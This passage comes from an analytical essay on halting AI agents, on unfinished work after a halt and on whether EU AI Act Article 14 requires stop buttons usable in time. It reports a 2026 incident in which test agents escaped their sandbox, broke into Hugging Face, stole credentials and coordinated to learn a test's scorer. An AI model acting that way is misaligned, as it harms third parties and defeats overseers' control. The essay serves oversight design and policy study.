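The list is not complete. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared store of software components that they were meant to read but not change. Perez counts the store as another place where someone could have intervened, since blocking access to it would have stopped the agents from communicating with one another.

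Perez concludes that no halt at a single place stops the whole system. This matters less for agents with few connections. If a payments agent's only outside connection is a single link to the bank, closing that link stops every new payment, even if the program keeps running. A coding agent with internet access and a command line can act in many other ways, so blocking one tool may achieve little. A firm can make an agent easier to halt by giving it fewer connections.

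When several firms control the six places, they also have to coordinate. Perez compares this with the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on technical access and assistance. But that agreement concerns compliance with the Act, and the article does not cover what the firms must do for each other during a halt.

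### What an interrupted agent leaves behind

The taxonomy by Nannini and colleagues includes a recruitment agent that screens CVs, books interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails. Suppose an overseer suspects that it is biased and halts it at 4 p.m. by killing its program. Six kinds of unfinished business may remain:

- **In-flight actions.** The agent has sent thirty rejection emails to the mail server, which is still delivering them.
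- **Half-finished transactions.** It has booked an interview in the manager's calendar but hasn't invited the candidate.
- **Scheduled jobs.** A further batch of rejections will go out at 6 p.m. from the mail service, which doesn't need the agent to be running.
- **Sub-agents.** The agent had passed two hundred CVs to a second agent on another server, and that one is still scoring them.
- **Live credentials.** The digital keys to the calendar and the applicant database still work for any program that holds a copy.
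- **Missing logs.** The program kept its latest decisions in memory and hadn't yet saved them, so nobody can tell which candidates it had ranked.

The agent's screen may be blank throughout, so the overseer could easily believe everything has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a more serious hypothetical case. An operator suspends a military logistics system after finding unreliable data. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a sub-agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

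The overseer can't close off these leftovers without knowing where they are. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider's basic compliance task is to make a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. They propose the inventory to find out which laws apply, but an overseer could also use it to see what has to be checked after a halt.

Sometimes stopping everything an agent left running is not enough, because people depend on what the agent was doing. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take days to recover. A safe halted state would need a backup that can run the electricity supply without the agent. H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, comes close to this by listing a switch to a backup system or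 an earlier version among the measures the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider requiring.

### Repairing unfinished work

Programmers had to deal with interrupted work long before there were AI agents, and they have three main methods.

The first is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the system's state that staff can restore or resume from after a halt. Databases use a related method to recover from power cuts. They write each change to a log before making it, and when they restart they discard any transaction that hadn't finished. But this protects only one database. Restoring a firm's ledger to its state at noon doesn't bring back money that its bank sent at 12:05.

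The second method is to make operations safe to repeat. If a program sends a payment and stops before the bank replies, nobody at the firm knows whether the payment went through. Sending it again might pay the supplier twice. An operation f is safe to repeat (programmers call it "idempotent") if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once:

f(f(x)) = f(x)

Repeating the instruction "set the credit limit to €500" has no further effect, but repeating "raise the credit limit by €500" raises the limit again. A payment instruction can be made safe to repeat by giving it a unique number, because the bank can then ignore a second instruction with the same number. This prevents duplicate payments after a restart but doesn't help if the original payment was wrong.

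The third method is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts an earlier one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a system for this in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with long database jobs, which could block other users' work for hours if the database treated each one as a single transaction. They proposed splitting such a job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and writing a compensating action for each step, C₁ to Cₙ. If the job stops after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

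T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose an accounts agent approves an invoice (T₁), records the payment in the ledger (T₂) and sends the money (T₃). If it stops after T₂, the ledger shows a payment that never happened, so the system reverses the ledger entry (C₂) and reopens the invoice (C₁). Garcia-Molina and Salem also included a command that abandons a job partway through by cancelling the current step and then running the compensating actions. A good stop button for an agent would do something similar.

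Compensation doesn't always restore the original situation. If the money has already left the account, C₃ can only be a request to return it, and the recipient may refuse. A compensating action can also fail, and Garcia-Molina and Salem accepted that a person might then have to intervene.

Compensating actions are harder to write for an AI agent than for a database job, because the programmer of a database job knows all its steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a firm would have to prepare a compensating action for every tool the agent can use. That is manageable for an agent with five tools but probably impossible for one that can run any command on a computer. Perez also cites a survey of agent security which suggests that many agents in use lack rollback or similar safeguards.

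### Halting the payments agent

In the worked example, the faulty agent has sent 45 wrong payments of €1,000 when the halt takes effect at second 90. Forty are final. The other five will become final at seconds 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98, unless someone recalls them. (As before, a recall in the same second counts as in time.)

Suppose the firm has a payment gateway, a separate program that passes the agent's instructions to the bank. A category 1 stop could then work like this:

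1. At second 90, the gateway refuses all new instructions from the agent.
2. In the same second, it recalls the five payments that are not yet final, using the firm's own credentials.
3. It revokes the agent's credentials, including any that sub-agents hold, and cancels the agent's scheduled payments.
4. It copies the agent's memory and the log of instructions to storage that the agent can't change, and then shuts down the agent's server.
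5. Staff compare the log with the bank's records to confirm that 40 payments are final and five have come back. They ask the recipients of the 40 to repay the money.
6. They restart the agent only after finding the fault and checking that the restarted agent won't send any of the 45 again.

The order of the first three steps is important. If the firm revoked the agent's credentials before recalling the payments, and revoking them took five seconds, three of the five payments would become final in the meantime. If it took ten seconds, all five would become final. The recall would also fail if it depended on those credentials. A clerk is very unlikely to identify and recall five payments within a second, so the gateway has to do it automatically when she presses the button.

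Suppose she cuts the power to the agent's server instead. The agent sends no more payments, but the bank's computers still complete the five pending ones, so €45,000 is gone. If the agent kept its list of payments only in memory, the list is lost too, and staff have to work out from bank statements which payments were wrong. The agent's credentials still work, so any sub-agent on another server can keep making payments.

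The restart, which cloud services often trigger automatically when a program fails, could be worse. With no record of its earlier work, the agent might begin the same batch again. If the payments have no unique numbers, the bank would treat them as new, and another 90 seconds could cost another €45,000.

An orderly stop also reduces the harm from a false alarm. If the five payments were correct, the firm can send them again, and the suppliers get their money a little late. A clerk who knows this has less reason to hesitate before pressing the button.

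### The UK guidance

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, published advice on running AI agents after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. The advice is interim, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

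The NCSC wants organisations to always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, according to the NCSC, stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and the organisation may also have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its link to the servers that run the model. In Perez's terms, the NCSC is telling organisations to prepare to halt an agent at several places at once.

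Other parts of the NCSC's advice would make a halt cleaner. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, so staff can revoke its access without locking out anyone else. It suggests having a separate program add credentials to the agent's requests, so the agent never holds a copy it could pass to a sub-agent. It also recommends logs that nobody can alter, and suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise.

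The NCSC also says that credentials should last for the shortest practical time. A short-lived credential limits the damage if someone forgets to revoke it. A fast halt is still necessary, because the faulty payments agent could send 450 payments before a 15-minute credential expired.

A firm that pulls the plug on an AI agent by cutting every connection at once may also lose its means of recalling payments. An article in Gulf News recommends that staff check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting the system. It also recommends that firms agree in advance who can approve a restart, since technical staff may know how to disconnect a system without knowing how the interruption will affect the business.

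### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has ceased all activity and can no longer reach any system. The article recommends running the drill on groups of agents that work together, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do as a group. It also recommends giving agents no access to systems until they pass.

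Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, describes a stop-command drill for a broadband company. An employee asks a test agent to make several simulated changes, including a queued message to a contractor and a queued update to a customer's account. Halfway through, the company withdraws the agent's permission. Someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the sub-agents' tasks ended and the logs recorded it all. Tsipursky warns against relying on a green light on the dashboard and suggests bringing in an outside evaluator.

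These checks cover most of what the recruitment agent left behind. A thorough drill would also halt the agent at different moments, since an agent that stops cleanly between tasks may still leave problems behind if halted during one. It should then restart the agent to see whether it repeats any earlier work.

A few successful drills don't prove much. If an agent halts cleanly in all n drills, and the drills are independent and resemble real faults, the highest failure rate that is still plausible (at the usual 95% level) is:

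1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 drills without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, and it takes about 300 such drills to bring it down to 1%. Simulated drills are easy enough to repeat hundreds of times, but a firm would have to start again after any major change to the model or its tools.

Both articles are proposals, and neither gives results from a drill. No published test from 2026 yet seems to measure how often agents halt cleanly, with queued actions, sub-agents and credentials all accounted for.

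The closest evidence comes from real incidents. Eurasia Review reports that agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. After noticing unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, the institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It found no real-world harm. The halt succeeded, but one agent had already created fake identities and proposed malicious code to a public software project. Ending the run could not have withdrawn the proposal, and the code stayed out because a volunteer or employee on the project refused it.

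OpenAI has changed how it stops its own agents since the Hugging Face attack. Gulf News reports that staff have 30 minutes to establish that one of its most severe alerts is false, and otherwise the activity should be paused. This helps when staff hesitate, because doing nothing leads to a pause, but half an hour is far too long for a fault like the payments agent's. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the delay while people decide, but OpenAI would still have to work out the shutdown sequence beforehand, as chemical plant designers do.

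## What does a late stop still achieve?

Defenders of stop mandates answer the argument about speed by saying that a halt too late to prevent the first wrong payment can still prevent all the later ones. Such a late stop takes effect after some harm is final but before the harm that would have followed.

value of a late stop = harm without a stop − harm already final − harm caused by stopping

Critics concentrate on the harm that can no longer be undone when the system is stopped. The harm that would have occurred without a stop is harder to establish, because someone has to estimate what the system would have done next. People often forget the harm caused by stopping, which can make a late stop worse than no stop.

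### Three shapes of loss

The faulty payments agent causes a steady loss. It sends €1,000 every 2 seconds, so in an hour it would send 1,800 wrong payments, or €1.8 million. By the time the clerk's halt takes effect at second 90, €40,000 is final. Suppose the halt costs the firm €5,000 in late payments and staff time, and also recalls the payments still in flight. Then it is worth:

€1,800,000 − €40,000 − €5,000 = €1,755,000

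The halt comes too late to stop forty payments but still saves almost 98% of the money. Each minute of delay costs another €30,000, so the button is nearly worthless if the clerk is away for an hour.

The calculation assumes that nothing else would have ended the fault within the hour. If the bank would have blocked the account after €100,000, the halt would be worth only €55,000. If the agent had only thirty invoices to pay, it would finish before the halt, which would then be a net loss of €5,000. A stop button therefore adds less when a firm's other safeguards are better.

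Some losses are immediate. If an agent deletes a firm's live database at 3 p.m., thirteen hours after the last backup, and re-entering the lost records costs €60,000, the firm incurs that full cost within about a second. Stopping the agent after 90 seconds saves none of it.

The clerk should probably press the button anyway, because she can't tell whether the deletion was the last one. If there is a 10% chance that the agent will delete the backups next, which would cost €2 million, stopping it saves €200,000 on average, minus the €5,000.

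A third kind of loss spreads. Suppose a faulty agent writes a wrong instruction into files that other agents read, and each of them passes it on. The number of corrupted customer accounts starts at one and doubles every ten minutes, and each account costs €1,000 to repair:

harm after t minutes = €1,000 × 2^(t/10)

Every ten minutes the clerk delays doubles the total cost. After an hour, the firm has 64 corrupted accounts, and waiting one more minute costs about €4,600. After two hours, it has about 4,100 corrupted accounts, and one more minute costs about €294,000.

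If the number of affected accounts kept doubling at the same pace, a firm with 5,000 accounts would run out of healthy ones after about two hours and three minutes. A halt at one hour would save 4,936 accounts, but a halt at two hours would save only 904.

This table shows how much harm can't be undone, depending on when the halt comes. It doesn't account for losses from stopping or the limit of 5,000 accounts.

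| Shape of loss | Halt at 90 seconds | At 10 minutes | At 1 hour | At 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (wrong payments) | €40,000 | €295,000 | €1,795,000 | €3,595,000 |
| Immediate (one deletion) | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| Spreading (corrupted accounts) | about €1,100 | €2,000 | €64,000 | €4,096,000 |

For the first hour, the spreading fault seems minor compared with the payments fault, but by the second hour it has done more damage. Someone who judges urgency by the damage so far will therefore wait too long to stop spreading faults.

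A late stop can still reduce the total harm, unless the loss is immediate or the fault has done all its damage before anyone reacts. Step 2 of the critics' argument, that a stop cannot prevent the harm, is true only of the individual harms that become final before the halt.

### Knight Capital

The best-documented late stop in a fast automated system happened at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

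The fault was in a router, a program that takes a customer's order, splits it into smaller ones and sends those to the exchanges. Knight had installed new code on the router over the previous few days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old program used to count the shares it bought so it could stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the old program.

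When the market opened, customers' orders on the eighth server triggered the old program, which kept buying and selling without registering that it had finished. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

Someone could have disconnected the router, even though no one could have reviewed those trades individually. Each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average. If the loss had built up evenly, a halt after ten minutes would have saved over $350 million. It probably built up less evenly, because Knight's staff made the fault worse partway through.

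They were trying to repair the router while it was still trading. They suspected the new code, so they removed it from the seven servers where it worked properly. Incoming orders then triggered the old program on those servers too.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that named the router and the old program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Following them up in time would have prevented the bad trades.

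Senior staff also noticed the unwanted shares piling up when the market opened. But the account holding them received shares from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the unwanted ones came from. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the day's average rate, the router took on that much in about a second, so only an automatic limit could have caught it.

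The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, the technology team looked for the bug while the router kept trading. The team could have followed a rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards without reacting any faster. Knight later paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

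The stop came far too late to save Knight from a loss that caused it serious capital problems. But the market was open for almost six more hours, and a firm already short of capital after 45 minutes could hardly have survived until the close if the trading had continued.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face lasted days, and two companies were in a position to stop it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for information that would help them pass the test.

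The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | probed OpenAI's internal research network | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | overloaded a shared software store until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
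| 7–8 July | found a new way to exchange messages and began reaching the internet | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | broke further into OpenAI's own systems | a monitoring alert reached OpenAI's staff |
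| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link, informed Hugging Face and began shutting down the tests |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems nine days before the company learned they were responsible. It found out only because agents had set off an alarm inside OpenAI while doing something else.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They had gone from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Stopping the agents could not undo the copying. But Hugging Face had replaced the stolen credentials it knew about, which made them useless to anyone who still had them. When OpenAI found some of the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face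 confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets its users download, and that its software packages were clean. If the agents would otherwise have altered these, the late stop prevented the largest possible harm, because the damage would have spread to everyone who downloaded them.

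It is doubtful that they would have done so. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face believed that they wanted the test's solutions. Either aim is narrow, and the agents might have left once they achieved it, which lowers the estimate of the harm they would have done without a stop.

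It is also unclear how much Hugging Face's defenders did to end the attack. They certainly removed attackers, but some had already gone. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and its investigators don't know why. Activity then dropped sharply toward the end of 13 July.

The attack grew more like the spreading loss than the steady one. More than 50 agents joined in within a few hours of the first message on their main message board, and about 1,200 eventually did. Part of that growth came from further batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, because many of the new agents found the board. Launching no more agents would have kept the group smaller, with almost no downside.

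Hugging Face's forensic team recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, according to a passage from its technical timeline that Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces. They stretch over four and a half days, which makes an average of one every 22 seconds. A daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* shows how uneven they were:

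| Day in July | Recovered actions | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,135 | 28% |
| 11 | 7,677 | 71% |
| 12 | 3,892 | 94% |
| 13 | 1,130 | 100% |

A halt at the end of 10 July would have come after more than a quarter of these actions but before the agents broke into the production systems. A halt one day later would have come after most of the activity, when the agents already had deep access. The worst of the activity fell on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

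OpenAI had an even earlier chance to intervene. Axios reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent the break-in. But this is OpenAI's judgement of its own system, made with hindsight, and an alert is useful only if someone acts on it. The staff who investigated on 27 June had an alert, correctly linked it to the test and let the test continue.

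Stopping that test might not have helped for long. On 5 July, OpenAI took the software store offline, and it then closed the weaknesses it had found. But the incident responders didn't yet realise how important the agents' messages to one another were. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and by 9 July agents had exploited a different weakness to get out. The halt was thorough enough by the standard of most stop buttons, but it helped for only a few days because OpenAI restarted the tests before it understood what had gone wrong.

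Hugging Face's stop was similarly limited because it protected only Hugging Face. The agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on 19 July continued until OpenAI halted the tests. In one of those runs, a different model recovered keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI's halt came a week too late for Hugging Face, but it stopped a second intrusion within its first two days.

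### How often does anyone stop an AI incident?

The Knight and Hugging Face cases are well known partly because they were unusual. For a broader picture, Perez used two language models from different laboratories to classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, following rules he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents he kept, someone stopped the system in around 240, or roughly 20%.

In cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, Perez looked at whether people lacked the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system. For informational, economic and societal harms, the obstacle was mostly legal or institutional. A stop button would do little for someone harmed by a false AI-written article if no one had the authority to make the publisher press it. For physical harms and for agents, the obstacle was mostly technical, which is the problem Article 14(4)(e) addresses.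 On this evidence, a duty to build a stop is better suited to agents than to most other systems people complain about.

The study is weaker evidence about how well stops work. If an overseer halts a faulty agent after one wrong payment, the firm recalls the money and nobody outside hears about it. Any collection of reported harms will therefore miss many of the most successful stops, and the true share of faults that someone stops is probably higher than 20%. Reports may also omit a stop that happened, particularly if they appear before the incident ends.

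Having two models classify each incident guards against the quirks of either one, but it doesn't make their judgments independent. Both read the same account, and models trained on similar text may misread it in the same way. A count of stops also doesn't measure how much harm each one prevented, so a halt after five seconds counts the same as a halt after five weeks.

### When stopping does harm

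The last term of the formula is small for a payments agent in one accounts department, but it can be very large when many other systems depend on the stopped system. IT Brew points out that shutting down an AI model could disrupt critical services that rely on it.

Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that a broader stop may cause more collateral damage. A stop can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or block one internet address or many. They want whoever orders a stop to look for the least disruptive one that will end the incident. Cutting off one customer's access may be enough against a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broad measures at once.

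If a vendor's AI service supports 200 firms and each loses €2,000 for every hour it is unavailable, stopping it costs them €400,000 an hour. Stopping it one hour into the spreading fault described above would save 4,936 accounts, worth about €4.9 million, so the stop is worthwhile only if the service returns within about twelve hours. When Anthropic had to withdraw two models from all users in June 2026, the public one took nineteen days to return fully.

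The cost of a stop therefore depends on how long the repair takes, which nobody knows when they press the button.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, so shutting everything down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. He would rather firms knew exactly what each agent could reach, so that they could revoke its access to one system and leave the rest alone. This is a good argument against a switch that turns off everything, but revoking one agent's access is also a kind of stop, and probably a better one than a full shutdown.

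The article also argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented several recent incidents, including those in which Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests. That may be true, but a late stop should be judged by how much of the later harm it avoids, not by whether it prevents the incident.

A narrow stop takes time to find. Ji and colleagues list what the person ordering it must know: where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Working all of this out during an emergency could easily take longer than pressing the button.

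Suppose the vendor needs ten minutes to work out which firm's agents are spreading the fault. It can leave the service running while it looks, or stop it first. At the one-hour mark the choice hardly matters, since ten more minutes of spreading costs €64,000 and ten minutes without the service costs the 200 firms about €67,000. Half an hour later, ten more minutes of spreading costs €512,000, while the outage still costs about €67,000. By then the vendor should stop the whole service and reconnect the unaffected firms as soon as it finds the source.

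## Would a button that no one can press in time satisfy the EU AI Act?

Stopping a system late can still be worthwhile, but that doesn't mean a button that only allows late stops satisfies the law. Step 3 of the critics' argument is that the law, or the people who apply it, will count a stop button as human oversight even if nobody could use it in time. No court has ruled on this, since Article 14 doesn't apply yet, and its text supports two readings. Under the strict reading, a provider breaks the Act if no one can ever press its button in time, while under the lenient reading, the provider only has to build the button and explain it in the instructions for use.

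### The strict reading

Article 14(1) requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose an AI recruitment agent emails each rejection as soon as it has scored a CV, and finishes the batch before the recruiter can open the console. Her stop button does nothing to prevent or minimise those risks, so it's hard to see how it makes her oversight effective.

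The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) is part of one of five abilities that the provider must give the overseer "for the purpose of implementing" the article's earlier paragraphs. Its only purpose is therefore effective oversight. The overseer must also be "enabled" to interrupt the system, and nobody can interrupt an agent that always finishes before they can press the button. Recital 73, in the Act's preamble, describes an overseer who decides whether, when and how to intervene to avoid negative consequences. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

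The strict reading gets some further support from the Digital Omnibus, the law that postponed the high-risk duties and also amended Article 4, on staff training in AI. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 4 now states that firms don't have to guarantee any specific level of knowledge, which makes it a duty to try rather than a duty to achieve a result. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text that includes the Omnibus, has no such sentence. The legislators evidently knew how to write a duty to try, and they left the word "effectively" in Article 14 unchanged, though they may not have been thinking about that article at the time.

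Even if the button satisfies Article 14, the provider could still breach other articles. Article 9 requires it to reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible and to ensure that any remaining risks are acceptable. Article 15 requires the system to be accurate, robust and secure. If the recruitment agent can wrongly reject three hundred people before anyone can react, the provider still has to explain why that risk is acceptable.

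### The lenient reading

The lenient reading starts from the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate", which qualifies all five abilities in Article 14(4). A provider could argue that expecting a person to react within a second is not appropriate, and that it has therefore complied with the Act. Article 14(4)(e) supports this argument because it describes the state the system must end up in but sets no time limit for reaching it. Article 14(3) lets the provider leave some measures to the deployer, so the provider can also say that timely use of the button depends on how the deployer staffs the job.

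Under this argument, a provider's duty would shrink as its system got faster. Article 14(3) supports the opposite conclusion, because it requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks and autonomy.

A better argument for the lenient reading comes from Article 14(2), which says that oversight matters "in particular where such risks persist" despite the Act's other requirements. On this view, the overseer's job is to handle the risks that other safeguards leave. For example, a safety component in a power grid might cut off a short-circuited line within a fraction of a second. No operator could press a button that quickly, but the automatic trip has already dealt with the short circuit. The operator's button is for slower faults, such as a sensor that drifts over an afternoon. It would be odd to call this design unlawful because the button is useless against short circuits.

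The most sensible interpretation is probably that each serious risk needs some measure that works in time. The strict reading therefore goes too far if it requires that a person be able to stop every kind of harm. If the provider relies on a person to handle a particular risk, that person must have a real chance of intervening. Otherwise, the provider must show under Articles 9 and 15 that something else handles the risk. The grid component passes this test, but the recruitment agent fails because its only protection is a button that no one can press in time.

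The words "prevent or minimise" could also cover a late stop. If the agent rejects applicants steadily over a day and the recruiter halts it after an hour, a court could reasonably find that her button meets Article 14(2). A button clearly fails only if it comes too late to prevent any of the harm.

### How scholars read Article 14

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published by Hart Publishing in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), she identifies three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, their comprehension of the system, and their working environment. A recruiter with an unusable button may have the authority and the comprehension but lacks the time to press it. Time presumably belongs under environment.

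In a podcast that draws on the chapter, Fink says that people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, and that oversight works best when its goals are clear in advance and suit what people can do. She also warns against relaxing other safeguards because a human is in the loop. Her view fits the idea of the overseer as a backstop, but it doesn't support a provider that has no other safeguards.

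Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, examined the Commission's original proposal. She called its oversight provision the first general and sharply worded requirement for human oversight of AI in European law, and asked who the overseer should be, what they must watch, and when. On timing, the final text requires only that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use.

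Other authors doubt that overseers can be effective. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts oversight as a necessary safeguard but criticises the Act's assumptions about human judgement and what overseers can know. A 2025 post on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, warns that EU rules on human involvement may create only the appearance of oversight. Gardhouse and colleagues, as described earlier, think that Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow and halt an agent in real time.

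These objections are mostly about whether people can do what Article 14 requires. They are compatible with the strict reading and may even depend on it, since a rule that required only a button would be easy to satisfy and would not be naive.

One policy brief counts in favour of the lenient reading. *Human oversight done right*, written while the Act was still a proposal, asked the legislators to acknowledge in Article 14 that people often can't assess an algorithm's recommendations, and called for empirical tests of whether oversight prevents harm. The final article mentions automation bias but doesn't require such tests. This omission doesn't prove that the legislators rejected them, because they may never have considered them.

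Nannini and colleagues take the most demanding view of the Act. They conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet its requirements if their behaviour drifts over time in ways that nobody can trace. They also argue that any standard for putting Article 14 into practice must address the gap in oversight that opens when a system takes many steps by itself. In both cases they assume that a provider can fail the Act's requirements despite having all the right features.

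### Checklists and experiments

Whichever reading is correct, for most uses in Annex III the provider checks whether its own system complies before selling it. Langer and colleagues, one of whom works at Germany's federal office for information security, expect the checks to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and an experiment with real overseers.

One item on their sample checklist is that a stop button exists and allows the overseer to intervene. Checklists are attractive because an auditor can confirm within minutes that the button is there and halts the system. But the auditor could also tick this item for a recruitment agent that finishes every batch before the recruiter can react.

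A longer checklist would help only up to a point. It could cover shift length, the overseer's skills and the number of agents one person watches, but Langer and colleagues point out that the list of such items is endless. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check, or whether evidence of failed oversight should trigger a new one.

Experiments measure whether overseers succeed, but they are expensive and require people who can design and interpret studies of human behaviour, which many small providers don't have. The results may not apply to another workplace, and an update to the AI system or a change of staff may make them outdated. Langer and colleagues also draw on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which treats the technology, the individual overseer and the working conditions as parts of one design. Testing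 the software alone would therefore miss much of what makes oversight work.

They suggest using the checklist and adding an experiment when its result isn't clear enough. This seems right for a stop button. If a system takes days to do harm, confirming that the button works may be enough, but if it can do harm within minutes, somebody should test whether people can press the button in time.

Langer and colleagues also write that without a concrete standard, small firms may avoid AI because they can't tell whether they comply, and firms that do use it can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The critics in step 3 predict much the same.

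### A test of the stop duty

A provider could test the recruitment agent like this:

1. It lists the faults that its risk assessment under Article 9 has identified, and works out the time to harm for each.
2. It puts ordinary recruiters in charge of a test copy of the agent, with their usual workload.
3. At random moments, and without warning, it introduces a fault. For example, the agent starts rejecting everyone who has a gap in their career.
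4. It measures the time from the first wrong rejection until the system's log confirms the halt.
5. It counts how often the halt came before the first wrong email went out. A recruiter who never notices the fault counts as a failure.

Because the tester introduces the fault, the tester knows when the first wrong rejection happened, even if each one looks reasonable by itself.

Suppose the provider runs forty trials, the agent can hold its emails for a while before sending them, and a halt also cancels the emails still waiting. The numbers below are invented. The last column gives the range of plausible true success rates (95% Wilson interval).

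| How long each email waits | Halts before the first wrong email went out | Success rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0 of 40 | 0% | 0–9% |
| 10 minutes | 10 of 40 | 25% | 14–40% |
| 1 hour | 26 of 40 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Until the next morning | 32 of 40 | 80% | 65–90% |

The button and the recruiters are the same in every row. A checklist item about the button would therefore have the same answer in all four rows, even though the recruiters fail completely as overseers in the first and mostly succeed in the last.

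The provider should also record how many wrong rejections each halt avoided, because Article 14(2) counts minimising a risk as well as preventing it.

This test has weaknesses too. To be realistic, the faults should be as rare in the test as they are at work. At one fault a month, forty trials with a single recruiter would take more than three years. A provider could instead test many people once each, as Anthropic did, but a small software firm can't easily afford that. The test also covers only the faults that someone thought to introduce. A provider that tests its own product also has an incentive to choose alert recruiters and faults that are easy to notice.

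### The Commission's guidelines

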